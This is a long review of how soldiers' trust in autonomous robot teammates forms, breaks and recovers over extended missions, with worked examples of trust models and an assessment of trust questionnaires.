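# Soldiers' trust in autonomous teammates over long missions, and how to study it

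## What human-autonomy teams are and why trust in them matters

A human-autonomy team is a group of at least one person and one machine that depend on each other to reach a shared goal, where the machine can choose some of its own actions. The machine, or autonomous teammate, may be a ground robot, a drone or software. Armed forces want such teams mainly because a machine can enter dangerous places ahead of soldiers. The benefit depends partly on the soldiers, who must decide, often quickly, how far to believe the machine and how much to leave to it.

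A 2025 article on military robots from Seton Hall University's Buccino Leadership Institute opens with an invented example. A squad halts at a tree line a few hundred metres from a derelict two-storey warehouse, and a four-legged robot goes in alone to map the rooms. Its heat sensors detect three armed people on the ground floor and two on a catwalk, and it marks a hidden weapons cache. The robot's report appears on the team leader's tablet, and the lead operator nods, deciding to act on it. Nobody can check the report without sending a person in, which is the risk the robot is there to remove. If the robot has missed a sixth gunman, the squad will walk into him, but if the leader doubts a correct report and sends two scouts to confirm it, they are exposed to danger that the robot could have spared them.

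Not every pairing of soldier and machine counts as a team. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, gives the criteria behind a review of 76 empirical studies: two or more members work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one autonomous agent has its own role and a significant degree of agency. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, set stricter requirements. They require the machine to have agency, meaning both the ability and the authority to act on its own decisions, and to communicate in a way that lets people understand what it will do next. People and machine must also share an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths, and each must need the other's work. The warehouse robot finds its own way, reports back and does work the squad cannot do safely, but it is unclear from the story whether it has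 any model of what the squad can and cannot do.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Two definitions of trust underlie much of the research. In a 1995 paper on people in organisations, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. In a 2004 paper on automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. These definitions differ because a soldier may have a good opinion of a robot and still be unwilling to stake a life on it. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral thesis that includes a military reconnaissance scenario, combines the two, defining trust as a willingness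 to be vulnerable to an AI agent's decisions and recommendations in pursuit of some benefit, expecting that the agent will help with the task, where there is uncertainty and risk.

*Trusted Partners*, a brief on military AI (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), uses "trust" more narrowly, to mean confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks. This meaning leaves out vulnerability, so a soldier with nothing at stake could score high on trust in a questionnaire based on it.

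A machine's trustworthiness is distinct from a person's trust in it. Following Mayer and his co-authors, researchers usually divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. For the warehouse robot, ability is whether its sensors can tell a rifle from a length of pipe. Integrity is whether it behaves predictably and in line with the mission. Benevolence is whether it acts to support the safety and success of the people it works with. Benevolence is an awkward fit for machines. Lyons and colleagues repeat Lee and See's point that automation has no intentions, so anyone who credits it with goodwill is really crediting its designers. They also think that as machines become more autonomous, people may begin to sincerely ascribe intentions to the machines themselves.

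Reliance is behavior, such as delegating a task, following advice or choosing not to intervene, and it does not always reflect trust. A soldier may follow a robot he distrusts because he is under orders, or delay acting on the advice of one he trusts completely because the rules of engagement require a further check. Researchers who record only reliance can therefore overestimate or underestimate trust.

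Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine actually is. Overtrust is trust above that level, and it lets the machine's mistakes go uncaught. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the operators fired on that classification with very little time to question it. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well, so misplaced trust was one cause among several. The Buccino Leadership Institute cites a 1993 laboratory study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which operators who relied too heavily on automation were less vigilant and slower to notice when it failed.

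Undertrust means trusting a machine less than its abilities justify, and its harm is harder to see because no accident reveals it. Konaev and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that supply convoys with soldiers in the lead truck and unmanned trucks behind it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. A commander who doubts the unmanned trucks and puts drivers back in them gives up that reduction, even if the trucks would have driven well on their own. Undertrust also takes soldiers' attention away from their surroundings. *When robots reshape teams* notes that people who trust robots less tend to interfere with them and check on them more often.

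So the aim is to match trust to the machine's trustworthiness, and more trust is not always better. This match is hard to maintain because the machine's trustworthiness changes with conditions. A self-driving vehicle that copes well on a clear day may do badly in heavy rain or on a road with faded markings. The Buccino Leadership Institute argues that the term "calibration" suits static automation but not machines that learn and adapt. Kox keeps the term but treats calibration as continual adjustment. In practice, both positions require repeated measurement.

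### The life cycle of trust, and what makes a mission extended

Kox describes a life cycle of trust with four phases. In formation, a person builds trust in the machine for the first time. A violation is any behaviour by the machine that lowers that trust, whether or not an engineer would call it a fault. Repair is the attempt to restore trust. Stability is a period in which built or rebuilt trust holds steady. The phases can come in any order, repeat, and perhaps overlap. For example, a squad might still be learning whether its robot can climb stairs while it recovers from a false alarm the robot raised the day before. Kox concentrates on repairs by the machine. In a unit, the people may do much of the repair themselves, by talking over what went wrong or by giving the machine easier jobs for a while.

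In an extended mission, people and a machine share work for weeks or months, rather than for a single session in a laboratory or on a range. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes how one Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun defended a contested intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones overhead detected Russian movement and relayed targeting data to a remote operator, who controlled the robot. Over six weeks, trust can be violated and repaired more than once. Missions of this length also raise questions that cannot be studied in a one-hour session, such as whether a long record of good service reduces the damage to trust from a later failure. Theorists call the goodwill built up by such a record relationship equity.

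### How far armies have gone by late 2026

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026, 25,143 in August, and about 112,000 for the year by early September. The United States is beginning to follow, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, though many American ground vehicles are more complicated than the cheap, expendable ones Ukraine buys. The best-documented recent US trial is Project Sandhills 2.0, which the Army's 20th Engineer Brigade ran at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. It tested breaching, which means opening a path through mines and obstacles. According to Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, soldiers built digital routes and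 sent autonomous trucks to carry out the breach. An Axios reporter at the trial saw that the trucks were Ford F-250 pickups with self-driving equipment, and that one carried a shotgun turret for shooting down drones (*At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026). The turret tracks targets by sound and sight, but a human has to authorise the shot. Allums, writing for the Army, calls the breaches successful and mentions that the trial collected soldiers' feedback, but gives no measure of how much the soldiers trusted the trucks.

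Since the trials, the US military has sought more money for autonomous weapons, planned a new command and trained soldiers for new jobs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is seeking roughly $50 billion to increase the stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, Defense News' *Recap* (2026) reports. In October the Army ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which will give priority to fielding autonomous breaching, resupply and reconnaissance systems, among others, by fiscal year 2028 (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). The Army trains about 30 soldiers a week as drone specialists under the job code 15X (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*). The first ten "robotics technician integrators", warrant officers with the code 390A, finished a 19-week course on 2 October.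 Their task is to advise commanders on how to use robots, because the programme's architect saw a gap in understanding from brigade level upward (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). Some soldiers may learn a robot's limits from such an adviser before they see it fail.

### Machines that people drive and machines that choose

Most of the robots behind the Ukrainian figures make few decisions themselves. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that ground robots there are mostly still remotely operated, which requires a constant link between operator and vehicle. Jamming, weather and terrain can break a radio link. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but it limits the robot's range and can snap. The robots' autonomy tends to be limited to specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the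 operator's screen. Few of the robots are used to fight. The manufacturer Tencore told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, that very few of its vehicles do so compared with the number that carry supplies.

Much of the evidence on trust concerns machines with a person at the controls, and it may not apply to machines that make their own decisions. When a remotely driven robot carries a wounded soldier to the rear, the soldier is trusting the vehicle, the communications link and a human operator. If the robot stops, he will probably suspect a jammer or a dead battery. When a machine picks its own route and goes the wrong way, the failure looks more like bad judgement, and it is harder to predict when it will happen again.

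Lyons and colleagues distinguish automation, which does a narrow job that someone programmed in advance, from autonomy. An autonomous system makes decisions independently of human control, has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. They concede that the distinction is partly subjective, since all machines run on algorithms. The Sandhills trucks fall in between, because soldiers chose the route and timing and the trucks did the driving. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA experiment closer to the autonomous end, in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

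More autonomy can also mean stranger behaviour. Lyons and colleagues describe a cooperative video game in which software-controlled spaceships that had learned to play by trial and error spun as they flew. The spinning made no sense to people, but it did not stop a human partner from playing well alongside them. A soldier who sees a robot do something similar cannot easily tell whether it is harmless.

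### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Calling such a machine a teammate is contentious. Lyons and colleagues defend the idea by comparing an autopilot with an autonomous drone. A pilot sets an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, although the pilot's life depends on it. They suggest that the same pilot would recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted human wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to give up control to the drone and believe that it will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues argue that people handle this kind of dependence with social habits that evolved in group foraging and warfare, and that a machine that engages those habits will work more fluently with its human partners.

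The comparison is a thought experiment, and the data behind it are modest. In one of the studies reviewed, researchers asked workers about technology the workers considered intelligent, and about a third called it a teammate. In another, people read descriptions of a technology without working with it, and they reported more commitment to it when the text made it seem interdependent, communicative and focused on the team. There is also evidence that a machine can do a team member's job without behaving like a teammate. In a simulated drone mission, three-member teams with one software member performed as well as all-human teams of novices, but they volunteered less information to one another, and anticipating what a partner needs to know is a large part of teamwork.

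The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he wants designers to speak instead of "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices", or supertools. He argues that talk of teammates blurs responsibility, encourages designs that imitate human sociability, and can lead people either to defer to the machine too readily or to turn against it. The concern about responsibility is especially relevant in an army. As Konaev and colleagues note, US Defense Department principles hold humans responsible for what AI systems do, in combat and out of it, so a sergeant cannot pass part of the blame to a robot. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors that members of the public choose for AI, adds that warm and human-like framings may lead to unwarranted trust and overreliance. The study covers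 public attitudes, so applying its findings to soldiers on a mission is an inference.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) seeks a middle position, modeled on the military working dog. It argues that although AI systems are not agents, at least not yet, soldiers should view them as teammates because treating an opaque and unpredictable machine like a hammer is risky. A handler expects a dog to have its own tendencies and learns what they are. By the same logic, soldiers should help troubleshoot and repair their machines so that they know why something went wrong. This approach is difficult because soldiers must treat the machine as a partner while remembering that it is not one. Research would need to test whether a tired crew can still do both in the fifth week of a mission.

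The two camps are partly answering different questions, so both could be right. Lyons and colleagues mostly describe how people behave with certain machines, while Shneiderman prescribes how designers should build and describe them. If soldiers grow attached to robots whatever anyone calls them, the label "teammate" may do little harm, or it may strengthen an attachment that already distorts their judgement. The Buccino Leadership Institute suggests that soldiers' views change with use and also depend on what commanders emphasise. Soldiers may begin by treating a robot as a tool, come to see it differently once it proves reliable, and discard it if it performs worse than its apparent sophistication led them to expect. In that case, "tool" and "teammate" partly describe stages in a relationship, and a researcher who asks soldiers only once will capture only one stage.

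## Theories of how trust changes over time

If a soldier's view of a robot passes through stages, something must move it from one stage to the next, but much of the early research on automation did not examine what. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call the usual approach a "snapshot" view, in which researchers give participants a questionnaire at the end of an experiment and look for whatever raised or lowered the score. This work has identified more than two dozen influences on trust, from the machine's reliability to the user's age. But a list of influences does not let researchers predict how a failure in the second week of a mission will affect trust in the fifth. Several theories now attempt this, drawing on very different sources, including research on marriages and the physics of magnets.

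### Single interactions and prediction errors

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) treats a relationship of months or years as a series of interactions, each of which affects the next.

Suppose a squad is about to send a robot into a building. The squad leader predicts the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence, then weighs that prediction against the risk and settles on a "trust stance", which applies to one machine and one kind of task. She might be open to the robot's map of the rooms, meaning she will act on it unchecked, but closed to its judgement about which people inside are armed.

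Her stance affects the work agreements between them. A formal agreement specifies who owes what to whom, and under what condition. For example, it might require the robot to stop and ask the squad leader for permission whenever it comes to a closed door. An informal agreement is an unwritten habit, such as letting the robot run ahead on a street it has covered many times.

After the robot goes in, the squad leader compares what it does with what she expected. The difference is a prediction error. If the robot does worse than she predicted, she lowers her estimate and perhaps adds a rule. If it does better, she may drop one. De Visser and colleagues call this loop passive calibration, and it can run without anyone thinking about trust. They expect it to bring her trust closer to the robot's actual trustworthiness over many rounds. But nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. The squad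 leader sees only a few runs, and if the robot gets through three buildings by luck, her estimate will move away from the truth.

Active calibration begins when one partner realises that the other has misjudged it and tries to correct the mistake. A robot that predicts it will perform badly in thick smoke could warn the squad beforehand, which dampens trust before the failure can damage it. If the robot does not predict the failure, it has to repair trust afterwards with an explanation or an apology. But a robot that keeps warning of failures that never happen may lose its partners' trust. De Visser and his co-authors also count an unexpectedly good performance as a trust violation, because it departs from what the partner expected. Kox uses the term more narrowly, only for behaviour that lowers trust.

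To do any of this, a robot needs a model of what its partner believes about it. The theory is meant for future robots with human-like social abilities, and a vehicle that a soldier drives by remote control has no such abilities. For these machines, the active half of the theory describes what people might do on the robot's behalf. For example, an operator might tell the squad that the thermal camera has been unreliable since the morning.

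### Relationship equity

The interactions leave behind relationship equity, a store of goodwill that two partners build up or use up over their whole history. De Visser and colleagues compare it to a bank balance, with helpful acts as deposits and harmful acts as withdrawals. When the balance is high, a partner can fail without much damage to the relationship, because people interpret the failure in light of earlier events. When the balance is negative, even a small failure can unsettle them.

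The idea draws heavily on John Gottman's research on couples. One of its methods is to plot a running total of positive minus negative expressions as two people talk. Couples whose total kept rising fared better in both the short and long term. Later studies found that the balance of positive and negative behaviour also predicted team performance. All of these relationships were between people, so experiments are still needed to test whether a soldier keeps a similar tally with a machine that cannot return his goodwill.

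Equity also feeds back into the work agreements. The theory predicts that partners with little equity will rely on formal rules, while those with plenty will work more informally. This would be hard to test in an army, because headquarters writes many of the rules and a squad cannot drop them because it has come to like its robot. Informal checking might be a better measure, such as how often an operator opens the video feed to see what the robot is doing.

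The greater obstacle is that de Visser and colleagues deliberately left the measurement of trust unspecified. They say this lets researchers apply the theory in many ways, but acknowledge that the theory is not ready for computation. This risks circular reasoning, because a researcher can say afterward that equity was high if a squad forgave its robot for a bad mistake, or low if the squad abandoned it. The theory is testable only if someone measures equity before the failure.

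They do offer a hint about how to do it, but they define equity in two ways. In some passages it is everything added minus everything taken out. In another it is the area under the running total plotted over time, which can give a very different answer. If a robot earns one point a day for 20 days and then loses one a day for the next 20, its balance returns to zero, but the area under the line is large and positive because the early successes count again on every later day. If the losses come first, the balance still ends at zero, but the area is just as large and negative. Under the second definition, first impressions therefore dominate the account for the rest of the mission.

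Three years later, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, restated the theory and said that good measures are essential to testing it. They sorted existing measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Measuring trust does not by itself measure equity, because two soldiers who trust a robot equally today can have very different histories with it.

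### Swift trust in new teams

Relationship equity takes time to build, but a squad may receive its robot the night before having to depend on it. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) explains how strangers manage to work together on a short-term job. With no shared history, they judge one another by role and category. For example, a patient trusts an unfamiliar surgeon because she is a surgeon, without having seen her operate.

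The same work proposed that trust forms faster when people deal with each other through clear roles rather than as personalities, and that inconsistent behaviour or blurred roles weaken it. It also proposed that swift trust is more likely when people depend on each other moderately than when they do so very little or a great deal. This would be a problem for armies, because a squad that follows a robot into a building depends on it a great deal.

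People in temporary groups often act as if they already trusted each other. According to *How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021), the idea that this behaviour can create the trust it assumes comes from the 1996 work. The paper's survey of 172 project managers gives that idea little support. Team composition had the strongest association with swift trust, reputation and institutional credentials had much weaker ones, and active efforts to build trust hardly mattered. Project managers are very different from a rifle squad, but the result suggests that a commander who wants quick trust should consider who is in the team before planning ice-breaking exercises.

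*Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming* (Haring, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to machines. A robot's role and category become "imported information", meaning anything people believe about it before they meet it. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can include past dealings with the organisation that supplied the robot. Surface cues such as the robot's appearance, the surroundings and each person's general readiness to trust also affect trust. Milivojevic and colleagues tried the idea with one person and two search robots, and they describe the resulting trust as provisional and possibly fragile.

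One reason swift trust forms is weaker when the teammate is a machine. The 1996 theory holds that trust forms faster where the pool of workers is small, and Kroeger and his co-authors attribute this to reputation, since people who expect to meet again have reason to behave well. A robot has no career to protect, and its manufacturer, which does have a reputation to protect, is not present with the team.

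### Trust that lags behind experience

Once trust has formed, it may be slow to change. *Human Autonomy Teaming: Proposition of a New Model of Trust* (Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hysteresis, a lag seen in magnetism. A piece of iron becomes magnetised in a magnetic field and keeps some of its magnetisation when the field weakens, so its present state depends on the earlier field as well as the current one.

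In the model, trust changes in response to the accumulated result of interactions in which the machine met or fell short of the person's expectations, so a single disappointment may change nothing. A soldier who has relied on a robot for a month might overlook two wrong turns and begin to doubt it only at the third or fourth. Once he has rejected it, it may have to perform well for several days before his opinion improves. The longer trust has stayed high or low, the harder it is to change, and it falls more steeply than it recovers. It also never returns to its starting point, because someone who has worked with a machine cannot go back to knowing nothing about it.

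The model assumes that the person has to keep using the machine, which fits military use better than most consumer use. A civilian who distrusts a robot vacuum cleaner can stop using it and never learn that an update has fixed it, while a soldier ordered to keep using a machine continues to see how well it performs.

Unrein and colleagues propose the model without testing it on their own data. They draw on earlier experiments, including one from 2013 in which errors at the very beginning of an interaction damaged trust more than errors after long use. They label the upper level of the curve "calibrated trust" and leave overtrust for future work, although a lag in trust should produce it. If a robot's sensors start to degrade in week four and the squad's trust stays at its week-three level, the squad now trusts the robot too much.

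### Good enough for the task

In both the longitudinal theory and the hysteresis model, trust ideally matches the machine's abilities. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, instead want trust to be good enough for the task at hand, which they call satisficing. They point out that the amount of trust a task requires can change during a mission even if the robot does not. For example, letting an unreliable drone fly near civilians requires far more trust than letting a slow rover map an empty building.

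When a team trusts a robot too little for a task, it can try to raise that trust, or it can reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control, up to driving the robot by hand. The second option, variable autonomy, is the most practical part of the proposal, because a handover takes effect at once and rebuilding trust may take longer than the mission. Webb and Hunt doubt that any robot could earn enough trust to make some morally difficult decisions alone. For example, if a robot is watching a building and a civilian nearby needs help to get away, they argue that a person should decide whether the robot stops watching to help.

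They would have the team agree on rules for such handovers before it deploys. After the mission, the team would go through the logs and ask whether a different step would have worked better, much as a unit does in an after-action review. They also expect trust to drift without any identifiable failure. A robot may lose trust because it stays out of sight or because people no longer understand its movements.

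Aiming for "good enough" trust can lead to different decisions than aiming for calibrated trust. Suppose trust and trustworthiness are both measured from 0 to 1, and a task requires trust of 0.6. A soldier who gives 0.7 to a robot that deserves 0.9 has enough trust to proceed. Someone aiming for good enough trust could leave it there, whereas someone aiming for calibration would try to raise it. If the robot deserves only 0.5, the soldier still has enough trust to proceed, but proceeding is dangerous. Webb and Hunt allow for this second case by recommending that teams dampen trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. That seems right, but it means their scheme still needs an estimate of trustworthiness. They also concede that the indirect measures it would use to track trust during a mission need firmer evidence.

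### A model that gives numbers

None of these accounts yields a figure that a soldier's rating could contradict. The model that Guo and Yang built does. It places trust between 0 and 1 and calculates it from two running totals:

trust = a / (a + b)

Guo and Yang model a person's trust at each moment as a beta distribution, a probability distribution whose mean is a / (a + b). Each success by the machine adds to a, and each failure adds to b. Successes and failures can carry different weights, and the starting totals represent the person's attitude before the first task. Guo and Yang estimate the starting totals and weights for each person with Bayesian inference, a method of updating estimates as evidence arrives, which combines the person's own ratings with those of earlier users of the same machine.

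In an invented example, a soldier starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so trust is 8/10, or 0.80. If a failure has a weight of 4 and a success has a weight of 1, one failure by the robot raises b to 6 and lowers trust to 8/14, or 0.57. It then takes 16 successes to raise a to 24 and return trust to 24/30, or 0.80. For a second soldier, who has seen a much longer and better record (a = 98 and b = 2), the same failure lowers trust only from 0.98 to 98/104, or 0.94.

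The second soldier has both more experience and higher trust than the first. To separate the effects of experience and trust, the table includes a third soldier, who starts with the same trust as the first (0.80) but has ten times the experience.

| Starting totals | Trust before | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8, b = 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 16 |
| a = 80, b = 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 16 |
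| a = 98, b = 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 196 |

The soldiers in the first two rows would give identical answers to a questionnaire on the morning of the failure, but by evening their trust would differ by 0.20. A single rating measures a soldier's level of trust but doesn't measure how firmly the soldier holds it.

With more experience, a soldier's trust falls less after a failure but recovers no faster. The soldier in the last row loses very little trust, yet the robot needs 196 clean runs to restore it fully, because a single failure in a near-perfect record takes many successes to offset. Long experience can also keep trust high after a machine stops deserving it. If the robot begins to fail half the time, ten more tasks reduce trust to 0.37 for the soldier who started from 8 and 2, but only to 0.82 for the one who started from 98 and 2.

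If the machine's reliability stays constant, trust eventually levels off. With the weights used here, trust in a robot that succeeds nine times in ten settles at about 0.69, and holding trust at 0.80 requires about 94 percent reliability. The gap between trust and reliability shows how much the weight on failures can lower trust over a long mission, but it does not prove undertrust, because a trust rating is not a forecast of success.

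Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials in about an hour. They predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that. The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang gave the older ones only the machine's performance history, without other inputs they were designed to use, such as the person's interventions.

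For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes, and trust fluctuated early on before steadying. But some people's ratings kept fluctuating, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout, however the drones performed. Guo and Yang call these two types "oscillators" and "disbelievers". A formula that predicts trust from performance is of little use to a commander with a disbeliever in the squad.

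### What the formula leaves out

Guo and Yang list some of the limits themselves. The model assumes that the machine's ability never changes and that every task ends in a clear success or failure that the person learns about immediately. The data also cover a very short period. Bustamante Orellana and Kang, who analysed a driving task with 16 participants, estimate that people needed about 50 seconds to judge the automation and adjust their trust. Weights estimated from an hour of this kind of work may not apply to a month in the field.

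The formula doesn't account for emotion. A failure adds the same amount to b whether it annoyed a soldier for a minute or kept him awake for a week. A researcher could give frightening failures a larger weight, but would then need a way to measure fear. The formula also leaves out why a robot failed. If one robot halts because enemy jamming cut its link and another halts because it mistook a shadow for a wall, both failures add the same amount to b, though a soldier might forgive the first robot and wonder what else the second will get wrong.

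A model that only counts successes and failures gives old events as much weight as recent ones, so ten successes and two failures lead to the same final trust in any order. Order probably does affect people's trust. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a screen alongside software agents and rate their trust after each round. A model that took the sequence into account predicted trust better, at least for people whose agents changed in ability between rounds, and the researchers suspect that recent events count for more.

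Forgetting could make trust fall further after the next failure, even when it doesn't change the current level of trust. If the soldier with a = 98 and b = 2 goes on leave and both totals shrink to a tenth while he is away, his trust is still 0.98 when he returns. But the next failure lowers it to 9.8/14, or 0.70, whereas the same failure before his leave would have lowered it to only 0.94.

The last omission is talk among teammates, which Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) try to add in *TIP*. In their model, when a person hears a teammate's rating of a drone, his own trust in it shifts towards that rating, and shifts further the more he trusts the teammate. In another example with invented values, a soldier has a = 8 and b = 2, so his trust in the drone is 0.80, and his comrade rates it at 0.50, a gap of 0.30. If his trust in the comrade is 0.90 and hearsay has a weight of 10, b rises by 2.7 and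 his trust in the drone falls to 0.63, although he has seen nothing go wrong.

The researchers tested the extended model on 15 pairs of people who worked with two simulated drones and exchanged trust ratings after each of 15 sessions. The typical error fell from 0.085 with direct experience alone to 0.057 for the more accurate drone, and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the less accurate one. Part of that gain arises because the extended model has two more adjustable parameters per drone and the researchers measured its fit on the same ratings they had used to adjust it. The model also assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and as a single number, which gossip, jokes and rank would make less realistic in a barracks.

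### Where the accounts disagree

Relationship equity, hysteresis and the Bayesian formula all imply that a long good record reduces the effect of a later failure on trust, so finding this reduction does not show which is right. Researchers could distinguish between them by studying a run of failures. Under the formula, with totals of 98 and 2, trust falls from 0.98 to 0.94, then 0.91, then 0.88, with each failure lowering it slightly less than the one before. Under the hysteresis model, the first few failures may not lower trust at all, and the drop comes later and is steeper. A researcher who collects ratings only before and after the run would see a fall in both cases and could not tell which pattern had occurred.

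The theories also differ on what happens when soldiers already distrust a machine. De Visser and colleagues expect even a small failure to destabilize a relationship with negative equity. In the formula, by contrast, a soldier with a = 2 and b = 8 starts at 0.20, and another failure lowers his trust only to 0.14 because it was already low. A success would raise it to 0.27, so one success changes his trust more than one failure does, even though failures weigh four times as much. Unrein's model predicts that he would barely notice the success if he had distrusted the machine for long enough.

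Webb and Hunt's account differs from the others when the mission changes. Suppose a robot has carried supplies without fault for a month, and its squad now wants it to carry the wounded. No prediction has failed and no total has changed, but in Webb and Hunt's account the squad may still have too little trust to go ahead, because carrying the wounded requires more trust than carrying supplies.

The theories differ again when a robot is destroyed and replaced by another of the same type, as must often happen with machines that armies buy to be expendable. Relationship equity belongs to two particular partners, so in principle it starts again from zero with the new robot. Swift trust suggests that the squad will judge the new robot by its category, and the old robot's record may now be part of what they know about that category. De Visser, Momen and colleagues describe an experiment that supports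 some carry-over, at least of distrust. When people supervising four simulated drones learned that one was faulty, they also checked the other three more often, although those three never made a mistake.

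## One-time surveys and what they miss

Each of these theories predicts how trust will rise or fall, and researchers usually check such predictions with a questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that found 30 separate scales for trust in technology, as well as many single-question measures. Researchers typically give the longer scales only at the end of a task, because a dozen questions in the middle would interrupt the work and might change how people deal with the machine.

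### The main questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in 2000. It has 12 statements about "the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers usually reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all 12. The wording is general enough for almost any automated system, but some statements only make sense if the machine has a character. For example, it is hard to apply "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" to an alarm panel.

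One of the favourable statements, "I am familiar with the system", is a problem on a long mission because a soldier grows more familiar with a robot whether or not it is any good. If his answer rises from 1 to 7 over a month and nothing else changes, his average rises by half a point, and a researcher would wrongly record a gain in trust.

Schaefer's 2016 Trust Perception Scale-HRI is specifically about robots (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "act consistently" or "malfunction". Some of the 40 items have an obvious military use, such as whether the robot will distinguish friend from foe or keep classified information secure. A short version supposedly has 14 items, but HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), a catalogue entry at George Mason University, identifies only 11 of them, and none of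 the 11 concerns friend and foe or classified information. Because people answer by forecasting a robot's performance, the scale is closer to a measure of perceived trustworthiness than of willingness to be vulnerable.

Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust separates beliefs that the other two scales mix. People rate how well 16 words describe the robot, four for each of four dimensions: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. The reliable and capable words give a score for "capacity trust", and the ethical and sincere words give one for "moral trust". A researcher can then see when a soldier thinks a robot is competent but doubts its honesty. The HRI Scale Database also lists a newer version with 20 items.

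The measure is based on the assumption that words such as "sincere" can describe a robot, but people may answer "does not fit". Under Brown University's scoring rules, researchers treat these answers as missing. If a soldier rates one of the eight moral words and marks the other seven as not fitting, his moral trust score comes from a single answer.

Many people think the moral words don't fit robots. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, told 78 people recruited online about an office robot that was guiding them to a meeting but wandered into an unrelated room and spun in circles. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot beckoned them away from a lit exit sign. Each participant filled in one questionnaire and could mark items as not applicable. Those who received the ethical and sincere words marked an average of 34 percent of them as not applicable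 to robots in general, compared with 7 percent for the capable and reliable words. Nobody marked any of Schaefer's items as not applicable to robots in general, but people judged about 15 percent of them not applicable to this robot.

The pattern changed when the researchers described a humanoid robot playing a game. Overall trust scores held up whether or not people judged some items inapplicable, but individual answers are harder to interpret. Someone who rates a robot 4 out of 7 for "principled" may mean that it is moderately principled or that the question makes no sense.

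### How well the scales work

The scales' popularity has little to do with how carefully their developers documented them. Reviewers for the catalogue check each scale against 13 guidelines on construction and reporting. Jian's scale meets six, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025). One criticism is that people in the original research judged single words, and the 2000 paper does not explain how those words became statements. Schaefer's scale meets four guidelines. The MDMT meets eight, or 62 percent, according to the database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), and is the only one of the three whose developers defined trust.

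Later evidence is more favorable to Jian's scale. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two experiments, each with 270 Americans who read a short description of an AI product such as a self-driving car. In the first experiment, some read that the product performed well and others that it performed badly. In the second, the descriptions varied the product's integrity instead. Scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the trustworthy versions, and they strongly predicted whether people said they would use the product.

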